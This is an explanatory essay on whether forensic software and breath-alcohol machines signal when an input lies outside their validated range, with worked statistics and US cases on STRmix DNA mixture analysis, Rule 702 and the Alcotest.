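# AI decision aids that tell institutions when their output is unfit as evidence

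## What makes a machine's output fit or unfit as evidence

Police forces, courts and prison services use software to match faces, interpret mixed DNA samples, compare voices and estimate the risk of reoffending. Developers and laboratories have tested each tool on certain kinds of input. On other kinds, its answers may be worthless, yet they appear in the same format as the good ones. Judges have rules for evidence from unproven methods, and forensic scientists have standards for testing such methods. It is unclear whether those rules and standards could require a tool to give notice when an input is unsuitable, or whether the notices some tools already give reach the people who rely on the results.

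Suppose a detective runs two photographs through the same face-matching program, and each time it returns a name with a similarity score of 0.94. The first photograph is well lit and taken from the front, like nearly all the pictures on which the developer tested the program. The second is a frame from a car-park camera at night, with half the face in shadow, and the developer never tested the program on anything like it. The two printouts look alike, but the detective can use the developer's tests to judge the reliability of only the first score.

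A tool's validated range is the set of inputs and conditions on which someone has tested it and shown that it works. DNA laboratories call this the "operational range", as Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a study of how laboratories test DNA software. The car-park frame lies outside the validated range. The name the tool gives may still be right, but nobody knows how often such answers are wrong.

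### Error rates and likelihood ratios

An error rate is how often a method gives a wrong answer in tests where the testers know the truth. Ordinary casework cannot provide one, because nobody there knows the true answers. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the error rate was one in 11 million, because the FBI knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. In a 2016 report on forensic science, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists advising the White House, pointed out that the witness had wrongly assumed that every mistake had been discovered.

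False positives and false negatives need separate counts. A false positive links two samples from different sources and can put an innocent person in prison, while a false negative misses a true link. Researchers tend to neglect false negatives. According to *The Neglected Error* (2024), validity studies of firearm comparison often report no false negative rate.

Small tests can also make a method look more accurate than it is. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest error rate reasonably consistent with an error-free record. That bound is 3 percent for 100 tests and 26 percent for 10. PCAST wanted juries to hear the bound because they could take "no errors found" to mean that the method makes no errors.

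Many forensic programs give no yes or no. They report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the findings are if one proposition is true than if its rival is true. For a DNA sample from a gun the sum might run:

- Probability of the findings if the suspect's DNA is in the sample, 0.8; if it is not, 0.002.
- Likelihood ratio: 0.8 ÷ 0.002 = 400.

A likelihood ratio of 400 multiplies the odds that the suspect's DNA is in the sample by 400. If the other evidence puts those odds at 1 to 10,000, the ratio raises them to 1 to 25, not to 400 to 1, so the suspect's DNA is still probably absent.

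Both probabilities in the ratio come from a statistical model built and checked on known samples. The program will still calculate a ratio for other kinds of sample. In *United States v. Ortiz*, a 2024 gun case in California, the ratio was 542 million, but the judge excluded it despite its size because the sample probably contained DNA from more people than any sample on which the laboratory had tested the software. Whether a ratio is fit as evidence depends on the tool's calibration, which is how closely the strength it states matches how often it proves right, and only tests on similar samples can establish that.

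### Why an average is a poor guide to an unusual input

In an invented test, the face-matching program compares 1,000 pairs of photographs, each showing two different people. In 950 pairs both pictures are clear, and the program wrongly matches 5 of them. In the other 50 pairs one picture is dark, and it wrongly matches 10. The overall false positive rate is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5 percent, but the rate is about 0.5 percent for the clear pairs and 20 percent for the pairs with a dark picture. An expert who quotes 1.5 percent for a dark picture understates the risk of a false match by a factor of about 13.

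The average error rate weights each group's error rate by the group's share of the test set. If the test set has no dark pictures, the error rate on dark pictures could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent without affecting the average.

PCAST wanted test samples to match the quality of evidence in real cases. It wrote that figures from full scanned fingerprints "would not be relevant" to smudged, partial ones. Likewise, it reasoned that an examiner who passes a test on DNA from one person has not shown any skill with complex DNA mixtures.

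Every case differs from the test set in some way, so on a strict reading no input is ever in range. A workable range is based on the characteristics known to drive errors. DNA software has dozens of these, and Jin and colleagues list three among the most important: the number of people in the mixture, the proportions in which they contributed, and the total amount of DNA. Such a range is still incomplete, because an input can be within every stated limit and be unusual in a way that nobody thought to measure.

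### Two kinds of validity

PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity. To establish foundational validity, studies by several groups, under conditions appropriate to the intended use, must show that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates. Validity as applied requires evidence that the examiner used the method properly on the material in the case. PCAST said the examiner must have proved able to apply the method and actually have done so, and must report the error rates and show that the samples in the underlying studies are relevant to the facts of the case.

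An out-of-range input usually looks like a failure of validity as applied, but the classification depends largely on how one describes the method. If the method is "face matching", the developer validated it and the detective misapplied it to the car-park frame. If the method is "face matching on night-time footage", nobody ever validated it. The description matters because for years many courts treated the two failures differently.

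### Rule 702 and the judge's gate

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), governs what experts may tell a jury. The side that offers the expert must show four things:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the facts of the case.

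PCAST meant foundational validity to correspond to the third requirement and validity as applied to the fourth.

The judge's role as gatekeeper comes from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Before it, many courts asked only whether a technique had won general acceptance in its field, a test from the 1923 case *Frye v. United States* that some states still use. Under *Daubert* the judge considers whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its operation, and its acceptance among scientists. None of the five factors explicitly mentions a validated range. The error rate comes closest, but a judge can accept an average rate as satisfying that factor without asking what inputs produced it.

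Lawyers distinguish admissibility, which is whether the court may hear the evidence at all, from weight, which is how much the judge or jury should rely on it. The judge decides admissibility, so an out-of-range objection that concerns admissibility can keep a result out of the trial. If the objection concerns only weight, the jury hears both the result and the defence's challenge to it, and must assess the statistics unaided.

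The drafters of Rule 702 wrote all four requirements as conditions of admissibility, but many judges treated the second and fourth as matters of weight. That led to the amendment of December 2023, which Capra (2024) recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. Daniel Capra, a law professor, is the reporter, in effect the chief drafter, for the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. The amended text requires the side offering the expert to demonstrate to the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets each requirement. The committee called the older rulings on weight "an incorrect application" of the rules in a note to the amendment. It added that judges assessing forensic testimony should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate.

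The committee had rejected a stronger, separate rule that Capra drafted for forensic experts. It would have required the side offering the testimony to show accuracy through studies "conducted under conditions appropriate to that use", which is close to a validated-range requirement. Members objected that the rule overlapped with Rule 702, that nobody had defined "forensic", and that it singled out one group of experts.

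Appeals courts seem to be following the amendment. WLF (2025), a legal advocacy group, points to *EcoFactor v. Google*, in which the full Federal Circuit quoted the committee's criticism of the older rulings. Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026), writing for an association of defence lawyers in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, count "arguably" ten federal circuits that now apply the rule as the committee intended. The older approach persists in trial courts. Six months after the amendment took effect, the judge in *United States v. Ortiz* repeated the older doctrine that the jury should ordinarily decide whether a sound method was misapplied, but found reasons to exclude the result anyway.

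Two gaps remain. First, under the committee's note, a judge need not make any finding on reliability unless someone objects, and a defence lawyer who never learns that an input was out of range has no reason to object. Second, Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) doubts that it clearly applies to a program's output when the only witness is someone who "pressed the button". The committee's draft Rule 707 would close the second gap.

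### Three kinds of notice

A standing warning is a caution attached to every result, whatever the input. For example, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has suggested instructing juries that machine-generated evidence is subject to error and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. An out-of-range flag is a warning about one input, such as a note on the car-park printout that the picture is darker than any in the tests. Abstention means the tool withholds a result.

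A warning's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it appears for out-of-range inputs divided by the rate at which it appears for in-range ones. A standing warning always appears, so its ratio is 1 and it cannot help anyone tell a good result from a bad one, though it may make readers more careful about the tool in general. A flag that appears for 90 percent of out-of-range inputs and 5 percent of in-range ones has a ratio of 18. This helps distinguish the two, but the flag still misses one out-of-range input in ten.

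Abstention is the hardest notice to overlook, but it has drawbacks. When a DNA tool abstains, it can't clear a suspect whom a result would have cleared, and PCAST noted that DNA testing during investigations had cleared tens of thousands of suspects. Abstentions can also distort the published error rate. PCAST imagined a method that, in 1,000 trials, gives 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct answers. Its error rate over all trials is 1 percent, even though every answer it gave was wrong. The error rate for a tool that abstains should therefore be calculated only from the answers it gives.

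### The path of a warning

An on-screen warning may have to survive seven hand-offs. The tool shows it to an operator, who writes a report for an investigator, who passes a file to a prosecutor, who discloses material to the defence. Defence counsel may raise the warning with the judge, and if the judge admits the result, the jury needs to hear the warning too. Years later, an appeal court or an auditor may have to reconstruct all this from the file. If each hand-off independently had a 90 percent chance of preserving the warning, it would survive all seven less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The 90 percent figure is invented, but it is not especially pessimistic.

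The early hand-offs matter most because much can happen before a judge is involved. Police may use a weak result as an investigative lead, which can direct further enquiries but is not itself proof or grounds for arrest. PCAST accepted exploratory methods in investigations but demanded a higher standard for prosecution. This works only if the investigator knows which kind of result is in the file. A defendant who pleads guilty may never get the hearing at which someone would have asked which kind it was.

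Information can also fail to reach the analyst. In the *Ortiz* case, police found the gun in a car carrying a mother and daughter. Relatives share DNA variants, which makes a mixture look as if fewer people contributed to it. Nobody told the analyst about the two women, though their relationship bore directly on whether the sample was in range. Laboratories have a decent reason to keep case details from analysts, since extraneous information can bias them. But they need a way to give analysts facts about the sample without revealing facts about the suspect.

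### Four questions to ask of any tool

1. Who states the range? With DNA software the developer tests first, and each laboratory must then run its own tests before using the program on cases. Jin and colleagues checked five laboratories' public reports against the US standard for such tests and found that all five could count as compliant, although none set limits on use based on the failures observed. Five reports is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a certificate of compliance can exist without a stated range.

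2. What tests the input against the range? It may be a measurement inside the program or a person's judgement. The San Diego police laboratory in *United States v. Ortiz* had a firm rule against analysing samples from six or more people, and the rule depended on an analyst's estimate of the number. The analyst estimated five, and the software ran.

3. Does the warning travel with the result? A limit printed beside the score has some chance of reaching a defence lawyer. A limit in the laboratory's technical manual will reach only a lawyer who knows to ask for the manual.

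4. What follows if someone ignores it? In *Ortiz* and in *United States v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded DNA results because the samples went beyond the laboratories' own limits. Exclusion is a real sanction, but it operates at trial. Rule 702 imposes no penalty on a detective who makes an arrest on the strength of a flagged result.

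## DNA mixture software and the limit on the number of contributors

When several people have touched an object, a swab from it yields a mixture of their DNA. Laboratories analyse such mixtures with probabilistic genotyping programs, which work out which combinations of people could have produced the sample. The 2026 review *When algorithms testify* names STRmix and TrueAllele as the most used programs and notes that a human analyst still oversees the important decisions. One of those decisions is how many people contributed to the mixture, which nobody knows in a real case. Laboratories set their validated range partly by that number.

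### From a swab to a likelihood ratio

The laboratory first copies the DNA at about 20 places on the genome, called loci, where people tend to differ. The variants at a locus, called alleles, differ in length. A machine sorts the copies by length and draws a graph, the electropherogram. Each allele appears on it as a peak, and more DNA makes the peak taller.

A person inherits one allele from each parent and so can add at most two peaks at a locus. Six peaks need at least three people, and seven need at least four. The analyst takes the locus with the most peaks, divides by two and rounds up. Three complications can make the answer wrong:

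- Copying sometimes produces stutter, a small false peak beside a real one. An analyst who takes stutter for an allele may count too many people, and one who takes a small allele for stutter may count too few.
- If someone left very little DNA, some of that person's alleles may not show up at all. This is dropout.
- Two people with the same allele produce one peak between them.

Peak heights help, because one person's two alleles should be about equally tall. A tall peak next to a short one suggests two people.

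The analyst enters the number of contributors. STRmix then proposes a pair of alleles and an amount of DNA for each contributor, predicts the peaks that this combination would produce, and compares them with the peaks on the graph. It changes the combination slightly and repeats the process, sometimes a million times or more. It returns most often to the combinations that fit best, and weights each one by how often it returns to it.

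The likelihood ratio for a mixture compares the proposition that it contains DNA from the suspect and some unknown people with the proposition that it contains DNA only from unknown people. Suppose the program gives a probability of 1 that one contributor has alleles C and D at a certain locus, and the suspect has both. If C makes up 10 percent of the alleles in the population and D 5 percent, an unknown person would have the pair with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01. The likelihood ratio at this locus is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. If the peaks fit equally well with another combination in which no contributor has both C and D, the ratio halves to 50. The program multiplies the ratios across loci, so five loci at 100 each give 10 billion.

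The assumed number of contributors affects the likelihood ratios. With an extra person there are many more possible combinations, so each gets less weight and the ratios usually move towards 1. With too few people, the program has to sort the peaks into pairs of alleles that no contributor had. Bright, Richards and colleagues (2018), in *Internal validation of STRmix™*, describe a five-person mixture with eight tall peaks at one locus. When they ran it as a four-person mixture, each person needed two different alleles to account for the eight peaks. One real contributor had two copies of the same allele, so the program gave that person a ratio of zero.

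### The disputed count in *United States v. Ortiz*

The San Diego police laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors. Before 2016 the limit was four, because five contributors produced so many combinations that the laboratory's computers crashed. STRmix could not enforce the laboratory's rule against six-person samples, because it relies on the analyst's count of contributors.

Prosecutors charged Francisco Ortiz, a passenger in the car where police found the gun, with possessing it as a felon. At several loci the electropherogram from the gun showed twelve peaks, which would mean at least six people. Dan Krane, the defence's expert, thought the peaks were real because even the small ones had the shape of true alleles. The analyst attributed one to stutter and another to "pull-up", in which one dye's signal leaks into the reading for another. That left ten peaks, which the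 analyst took to mean five people. The laboratory then reported the ratio of 542 million, though it would have reported nothing if the analyst had accepted either peak as real.

The judge, Gonzalo Curiel, doubted the count even if the analyst had read the peaks correctly. The mother and daughter in the car share at least one allele at every locus. If both had left DNA on the gun, the ten visible peaks would represent at least eleven alleles, which would require at least six people. The sample was also small, at 450 picograms (trillionths of a gram) against a recommended 500. According to the testimony, each run through the machine used up about 15 percent of it. The analyst based the count on the third run, when roughly 72 percent was left (0.85²), so some alleles could easily have gone undetected. The analyst conceded, "I can't say for certain it's not a six-person mixture", but still thought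 five was the best estimate.

Ortiz did not dispute that STRmix works for up to five people. The question under Rule 702 was whether the laboratory had stayed within that range, and Curiel had two sources for considering the number of contributors in answering it. The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), which writes guidelines for American forensic laboratories, says a laboratory should test a range of contributor numbers "to define the limitations of the software". PCAST told judges in a 2017 addendum to check that the published studies cover samples like the one in the case, including the number of contributors. PCAST's own range in 2016 was limited to three contributors, with the suspect supplying at least 20 percent of the DNA. An equal share of a six-person mixture is under 17 percent.

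Curiel excluded the result because the prosecution had failed to show that STRmix "performed an analysis that it was validated to perform". He would also have excluded it under Rule 403, which lets a judge keep out evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Neither expert had accounted for the mother and daughter, so jurors would have had to work out the effect on the number of contributors themselves. Even if they decided that six people had contributed, they would have had trouble disregarding the figure of 542 million.

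### How often analysts miss the sixth person

The order in *United States v. Ortiz* cites a 2015 study by Michael Coble and colleagues, *Uncertainty in the number of contributors in the proposed new CODIS set*, which simulated tens of billions of mixtures. Because contributors share alleles, about 86 percent of the six-person mixtures looked like mixtures from five or fewer people. At that rate, a laboratory that rejects samples that appear to have six or more contributors would reject about 14 of every 100 six-person samples and run the other 86. The order also cites a rate of up to 99 percent from the same study, at which the laboratory would reject one.

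Bright and colleagues object that the simulation by Coble and colleagues ignored peak heights, which analysts use. Their own study pooled 2,825 mixtures of known composition, each with three to six contributors, from 31 laboratories. The laboratories had estimated the number of contributors by their usual procedures, without knowing the true number. The results give the objection some support for five-person mixtures. Analysts correctly identified 36 percent of these, whereas Coble and colleagues put the chance of doing so by counting alleles alone below 1 percent.

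Peak heights did not help analysts identify six-person mixtures. The analysts assigned five or fewer contributors to all 65 of these mixtures. If the 65 tests were independent, the bound from the previous section would cap the true detection rate at about 4.5 percent. But all 65 came from one laboratory, so they were not really independent and the cap could be higher.

An analyst's verdict of "no more than five" contributors is hardly any evidence that a sample is within the software's limit, so the limit is a weak safeguard. Suppose that analysts never mistake five people for six, and that five- and six-person mixtures are equally common among a laboratory's hardest samples. Given Coble's 86 percent, the verdict lowers the chance of a sixth contributor only from 50 percent to 46 percent.

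Bright's figures suggest the same thing when we start from the laboratories' labels. The laboratories labelled 98 mixtures as five-person. About 66 of these were among the 182 real five-person mixtures, so the other 32 or so, about a third, must have had a different number of contributors. The proportion of wrong five-person labels in casework depends on how common six-person samples are, which nobody knows.

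In 2011, when laboratories commonly examined 13 loci, *Estimating the number of contributors to two-, three-, and four-person mixtures* cited an estimate that 76 percent of four-person mixtures would look like mixtures from two or three people. Newer kits copy more loci, and analysts now seldom undercount the contributors to three-person mixtures. But better methods have also led laboratories to accept more complex samples, and the count is unreliable for mixtures of five or six people.

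A third study gives more favourable results. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2023), in *Variation in Assessments of Suitability and Number of Contributors for DNA Mixtures*, sent electropherogram data for 29 mixtures to 134 analysts in 67 laboratories. The analysts said whether each mixture was suitable for analysis and, if so, how many people had contributed to it. Curiel concluded from the study that only 5 percent of analysts identified the five-person mixtures correctly and that none identified the six-person mixture correctly. Those percentages are a poor measure of the range check, because only analysts who accepted a mixture gave a number. Most laboratories refused the five- and six-person mixtures, and they gave too many contributors as a reason in 95 percent of the refusals.

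The check worked better here largely because most laboratories had lower limits than San Diego's. Of the 86 that described their policies, 50 set the limit at four people, 12 at three and only 12 at five. The six-person mixture had at most nine alleles at any locus, which proves that it came from at least five people. That is enough for a laboratory with a limit of four to refuse the sample, but one with a limit of five that counted only alleles would have accepted it.

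The laboratories did not always follow their own rules. Hicklin and colleagues used each laboratory's limits on contributors and DNA quantity to work out which mixtures it should have refused. The laboratories refused 81 percent of those. Undercounting the contributors explained many of the rest, often because the analyst had reported an open-ended number such as "at least four," which can pass a limit of four even though the mixture may have five or six contributors.

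Of the 86 laboratories, 83 count contributors by hand, and 74 require the analyst to record a number before seeing the suspect's profile. But 38 of those 74 let the analyst change it afterwards, and 46 of the 86 allow a change after the statistics are done. There can be good scientific reasons to revise a count, but a revision at that stage could bring a sample back within the limit after the analyst knows what the result would be.

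### Other courts, other doubts

Orrick (2019), the judge in *United States v. Williams*, had already excluded a result on similar grounds. The Serological Research Institute, a laboratory, had validated the program, Bullet, for mixtures of DNA from two to four people. The sample came from a door handle of the rental car in which two men had been shot in 2008. An analyst found seven alleles at each of two loci, concluded that there were "at least four contributors" and entered four into the program. Bullet gave a ratio of 270,000 for the defendant, Reginald Elmore.

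Six years earlier, the institute's director had reported at least five people on the same handle. The director now said that count was probably a mistake but had no record of the reasons for it. The later analyst had only 0.65 nanograms of DNA, a third less than recommended, and the sample had degraded since the first test. One locus also showed a faint eighth peak. If the peak was real, four people could account for the results only if each had two different alleles at that locus, no two people shared an allele there, and no allele had dropped out. The institute had also undercounted the contributors in every known five-person mixture it used to test its DNA-copying kit.

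The prosecution had to show that the mixture was within Bullet's limit on contributors. Orrick found that it had not done so, without finding that five people had touched the handle. The burden of proof matters a great deal because neither side can prove the number of contributors in a borderline case. If the defence had to prove that there was a fifth person, nearly every undercounted sample would be admitted.

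In *United States v. Lewis*, a 2020 case in Minnesota, the court allowed a STRmix result from what the laboratory took to be four people. The judge reviewed studies by the developers and the FBI and found the software valid for up to four contributors. According to the prosecution in *Ortiz*, the laboratory in *Lewis* had an error rate of 55 to 65 percent in counting contributors and could not process five-person mixtures. Curiel distinguished the case because there was little evidence in *Lewis*, apart from those general error rates, that the analyst had undercounted the contributors to that sample.

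Distinguishing general error rates from signs of a problem in a particular sample is reasonable, since a judge who excluded evidence on general error rates alone would exclude many good results. But the distinction favours samples that hide how many people contributed to them. If a six-person mixture shows twelve peaks at one locus, the defence has grounds to challenge the result. If shared alleles reduce the peaks to nine, the defence lacks that sign of a problem, and the result is more likely to be admitted.

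The best-known appeal decision concerns a different validation limit, the smallest contribution to a mixture. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Sutton (2021) wrote the federal appeals court opinion that reversed a trial judge's exclusion of STRmix evidence. The sample, again from a gun, had three contributors. STRmix attributed 7 percent of the DNA, about 49 picograms or eight to nine cells, to the contributor who matched Daniel Gissantaner, and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge thought the laboratory had not validated the software for such small contributions. The laboratory had tested a mixture in which one person supplied 3.2 percent of the DNA, or 32 picograms, but its summary did not mention such mixtures, and its supplementary data lacked the likelihood ratios and false positive rates for them. Sutton left those gaps to be raised in cross-examination.

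The sample was therefore within the range the laboratory had tested for amount and proportion of DNA. It is less clear whether the laboratory had shown that the software worked in that range, because an outsider cannot tell how the tests went without the false positive rates. Sutton also found it puzzling to trust STRmix's estimate that the contribution was 7 percent but doubt its result for a 7 percent contributor. The two positions are compatible, because it is easier to tell that someone left little DNA than to identify them. The court decided the case before the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, but the result might well be the same today because Sutton first found that the laboratory had applied the method reliably.

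| Case | Validated range | Analyst's reading | Reasons for doubt | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Williams* (2019) | Up to four people | Four people | Earlier count of five, degraded sample, laboratory's failures on five-person tests | Excluded |
| *Lewis* (2020) | Up to four people | Four people | General error rates | Admitted |
| *Gissantaner* (2021) | Tests down to 3.2 percent and 32 picograms | 7 percent and 49 picograms | No false positive rates for such samples | Admitted |
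| *Ortiz* (2024) | Up to five people | Five people | Twelve peaks, relatives in the car, small sample | Excluded |

### Does a miscount favour the defendant?

The prosecution in Ortiz also argued that even if six people had contributed, a wrong count would only make STRmix more conservative, so it would not put an innocent person at risk. On this view, the limit on contributors protects the quality of the statistics, and exceeding it harms only the prosecution.

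Undercounting tends to exclude true contributors, as with the person who had two copies of one allele. Bright and colleagues compared their mixtures with simulated profiles of people who had not contributed, making about 20 million comparisons. In theory, an unrelated person should get a likelihood ratio of 10,000 or more at most once in 10,000 comparisons, which would allow up to 2,000 such results, but there were 20. The largest was about 506,000, less than a thousandth of the figure reported for Ortiz.

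But undercounted mixtures produced six of those 20 false inclusions. The highest ratio among the six was 134,486, and one of the six came from a six-person mixture that the laboratory had counted as four. Nobody can say whether the miscounts caused these false inclusions without rerunning the mixtures with the true number of contributors. They do show that undercounting does not reliably prevent the software from including someone who left no DNA. The San Diego laboratory's own tests also produced several false inclusions when it undercounted five-person mixtures, though no ratio exceeded 539.

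The FBI study that the prosecution cited is much weaker support. It tested undercounting on only three mixtures, each of three people, and found no effect. Zero failures in three tests is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 63 percent. None of the studies before the court had run a six-person mixture with the number of contributors set to six, so there was no correct result to compare with the undercounted one.

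The protective effect also seems to fade as mixtures become more complex. Costa, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of considering different numbers of contributors in identification problems*, reran 152 samples from real Portuguese cases with different numbers of contributors. When they entered two contributors for mixtures an expert had put at three, STRmix gave an error message or a ratio of zero in 87 percent of cases. This is close to an automatic out-of-range flag, although nobody designed it as one. Larger mixtures have more shared alleles and more ways to fit too few people to the peaks. Bright and colleagues found that undercounting no longer excluded anyone in mixtures run as five-person. The situation alleged in Ortiz, a six-person sample entered as five, falls in this group.

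A miscount can also change the strength of a result without changing its direction. In *Williams*, the ratio fell from 270,000 to about 60,000 when the analyst reran the analysis assuming five contributors, so the lower count had produced stronger evidence against the defendant. Orrick refused to rely on the second figure for any purpose because the laboratory had not validated Bullet for five contributors. In the Portuguese samples, adding one contributor changed the STRmix ratio by a factor of more than 10,000 in 4 percent of the mixtures first estimated to have two contributors and 13 percent of those estimated to have three. In the most extreme case, the ratio fell from about 2 × 10²² to 6.5 million. Costa and colleagues ran each analysis only once, so randomness in the program's search may explain some of these changes. They also did not test non-contributors, so they could not measure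 the risk to an innocent suspect.

A miscount alone seems unlikely to give an unrelated person a ratio of 542 million, but nobody has tested this at anything near the required scale. The theoretical limit on false inclusions assumes that the program's model is right, including the number of people, and Bright's six-person mixtures account for only about 650,000 comparisons, all from one laboratory's samples. Curiel also pointed out that San Diego's own practice contradicted the argument that the count does not matter, because the laboratory's manual forbids running every six-person sample as five. And a result that is conservative for one suspect may hurt another. If an undercount excludes the person who held the gun, an innocent defendant loses evidence that would have pointed to someone else.

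### Would a limit of ten solve the problem?

Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, claims the program is validated for mixtures of up to ten people. A limit that high would make the dispute in Ortiz less important, because a sample with either five or six contributors would be within it. Other programs have lower limits. For example, *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke, 2022) reports tests on mixtures of two to five people.

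However, the range also depends on how much DNA each person contributed. If ten people had contributed equally to the 450 picograms in Ortiz, each would have left 45 picograms, or about eight cells. A study of ten-person mixtures with plenty of DNA would be of little help in judging that sample. The number of different groups of people tested also matters, because diluting the DNA of one group of ten in many ways still tests only one pattern of shared alleles. PCAST complained that studies of four- and five-person mixtures often drew on only a few sets of people, and Bright's 98 apparent five-person mixtures came from 14 combinations of people.

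A developer's range does not automatically apply to a laboratory, because each laboratory must run its own tests. PCAST also warned that different programs can give different results for the same mixture, so a TrueAllele study could not have supported the STRmix result in Ortiz.

A court's approval of a program may not settle the range either. In 2023 Chief Judge Matthew Brann of a federal court in Pennsylvania denied a challenge to a DNA identification system in another gun case, in an opinion that Cybergenetics hosts on its website. He cited peer review, studies of how often the system falsely matched known non-contributors, compliance with standards and general acceptance. Those findings support the system's foundational validity, but its validity as applied still depends on the sample in each new case.

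A simpler remedy is to leave a margin. A laboratory that has validated its software for five people could accept only samples that appear to have four or fewer contributors. It would then reject the six-person mixture in Hicklin's study, whose nine alleles show at least five contributors, and it would have rejected the gun sample in Ortiz based on the analyst's own count. It would lose some usable five-person samples and still accept a six-person mixture that appears to have four contributors. But a margin requires no new software, and a laboratory could choose the size of the margin from its own record of counting errors.

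Software could also do part of the counting. *Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation* (2017) describes a program that tries one to four unknown contributors and keeps the number that best explains the peaks. This search is flawed as a range check because it can never report more than four. To flag out-of-range mixtures usefully, the program would have to test numbers above its validated limit and report how well they fit, while withholding the likelihood ratios it calculates for them.

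## Breath-alcohol machines that refuse to give a number

STRmix ran the sample in *Ortiz* because it had to accept the analyst's count of contributors. Evidential breath testers, an older technology that doesn't use AI, measure several features of their input and withhold the result if any is outside its allowed range. When they do report a number, it matters a great deal because in New Jersey and Washington State, driving with an alcohol concentration of 0.08 percent is an offence in itself, so the prosecution need not show that the driver was impaired.

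New Jersey's police replaced their ageing breathalyzers with Draeger's Alcotest 7110. Hoens (2008), in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, described its routine step by step for the state's Supreme Court. The machine shines infrared light through the breath sample and passes a little of the sample to a fuel cell, where alcohol produces a current, so each breath gives two readings. It then estimates blood alcohol by assuming that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath, an assumption that understates the level for most people.

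### The checks, in order

1. Alcohol left in the mouth would inflate the reading, so the software blocks the test until 20 minutes after the arrest. The operator must watch the driver throughout and restart the wait if the driver swallows anything or regurgitates. This check is weak, because the operator types in the time of arrest and the machine cannot detect a lapse in watching. The printout will look normal, and the defence must bring out the lapse by questioning the operator.

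2. The machine samples the room air for chemicals that could affect the reading. It repeats this "blank" test after each breath to confirm that the chamber is clear.

3. It measures vapour from a solution of known strength, 0.10 percent. If the answer is outside 0.095 to 0.105, the test stops and the printout reports an invalid control test.

4. The driver blows. The breath must reach 1.5 litres, last 4.5 seconds and flow at 2.5 litres a minute or more, and the infrared reading must level off, which happens only when air arrives from deep in the lungs. Otherwise the machine gives an error such as "minimum volume not achieved" and calculates no alcohol level from that breath.

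5. Another substance in the breath, such as acetone, could register as alcohol. The infrared and fuel-cell methods should respond to it differently, which would push the two readings apart and make the sample likely to fail the final check.

6. After a two-minute pause the driver blows again, giving four readings in all. If they are too far apart, the machine asks for a third breath. If they agree, it reports the lowest and cuts off the third decimal, so 0.089 becomes 0.08.

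If a test ends without a number, the prosecution has to rely on what the officers saw of the driver. But if the breath sample failed, the operator can record a refusal instead of ending the test, and refusing is an offence with severe penalties. The machine shows the same error message whether the driver can't blow hard enough or won't, so its failure to give a number can become evidence against the driver.

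Washington State requires such checks by statute. Appelwick (2013), in *State of Washington v. King County District Court West Division*, lists eight conditions for admitting a breath test. For example, every blank must read .000, the control must fall between .072 and .088, and the two breath samples must agree to within 10 percent of their mean. A result that fails any condition does not meet the statute's requirements for admission. In *Ortiz*, by contrast, the judge had to hear experts argue over whether the sample was in range. Once the prosecution has met all eight conditions, the jury considers any other doubt about accuracy when deciding how much weight to give the result.

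Judges in Kitsap County excluded results from Draeger machines because the software cut off the mean at four decimal places before checking for agreement within the 10 percent range, although the state's rules called for rounding. The Chronicle's *Court throws out breathalyzer data, says machines don't comply with Washington law* reported that the judges also found the state toxicologist had submitted "false or misleading testimony" on the point in tens of thousands of cases. The Washington Supreme Court reversed the exclusion in *State v. Keller* (2024). According to The Daily Herald, it held that no state law required the instrument "itself" to do the calculation at the time of the test. The two methods differ by no more than 0.0001, but the ruling means that a range check can be a legal requirement even if the machine does not perform it.

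### The conditions in *State v. Chun*

Twenty New Jersey drivers challenged the Alcotest, and in 2008 the court found it reliable subject to conditions. One condition concerned the tolerance, which is the largest spread between readings that the machine accepts. The original software allowed a gap of 0.01, or 10 percent, between the highest and lowest readings. A trial court then misdescribed this as 10 percent on either side of the mean, which is twice as wide. Thomas Brettell, who ran the state's forensic laboratory, knew the description was mathematically wrong. The state still had Draeger reprogram the machine to match it, partly because critics had complained that the Alcotest required third breaths too often. After the change, the machine almost never required a third breath.

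Hoens gave the example of readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, with a mean of 0.086. The doubled tolerance ran from 0.076 to 0.096, so the machine would have accepted all four and reported 0.08, the legal limit. The court set the tolerance at 0.005 or 5 percent of the mean on each side, whichever is greater. That range, 0.081 to 0.091, excludes the 0.080 reading. The state argued that the wider tolerance had not affected anyone's rights. The court disagreed because a third breath might have cleared some drivers, and it barred out-of-tolerance results as proof that a driver was over the limit.

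The people who set a machine's limits may have reasons unrelated to accuracy for wanting fewer abstentions, and here they got fewer by changing a setting. A driver could not have known from the printout that the machine had accepted readings it would once have rejected.

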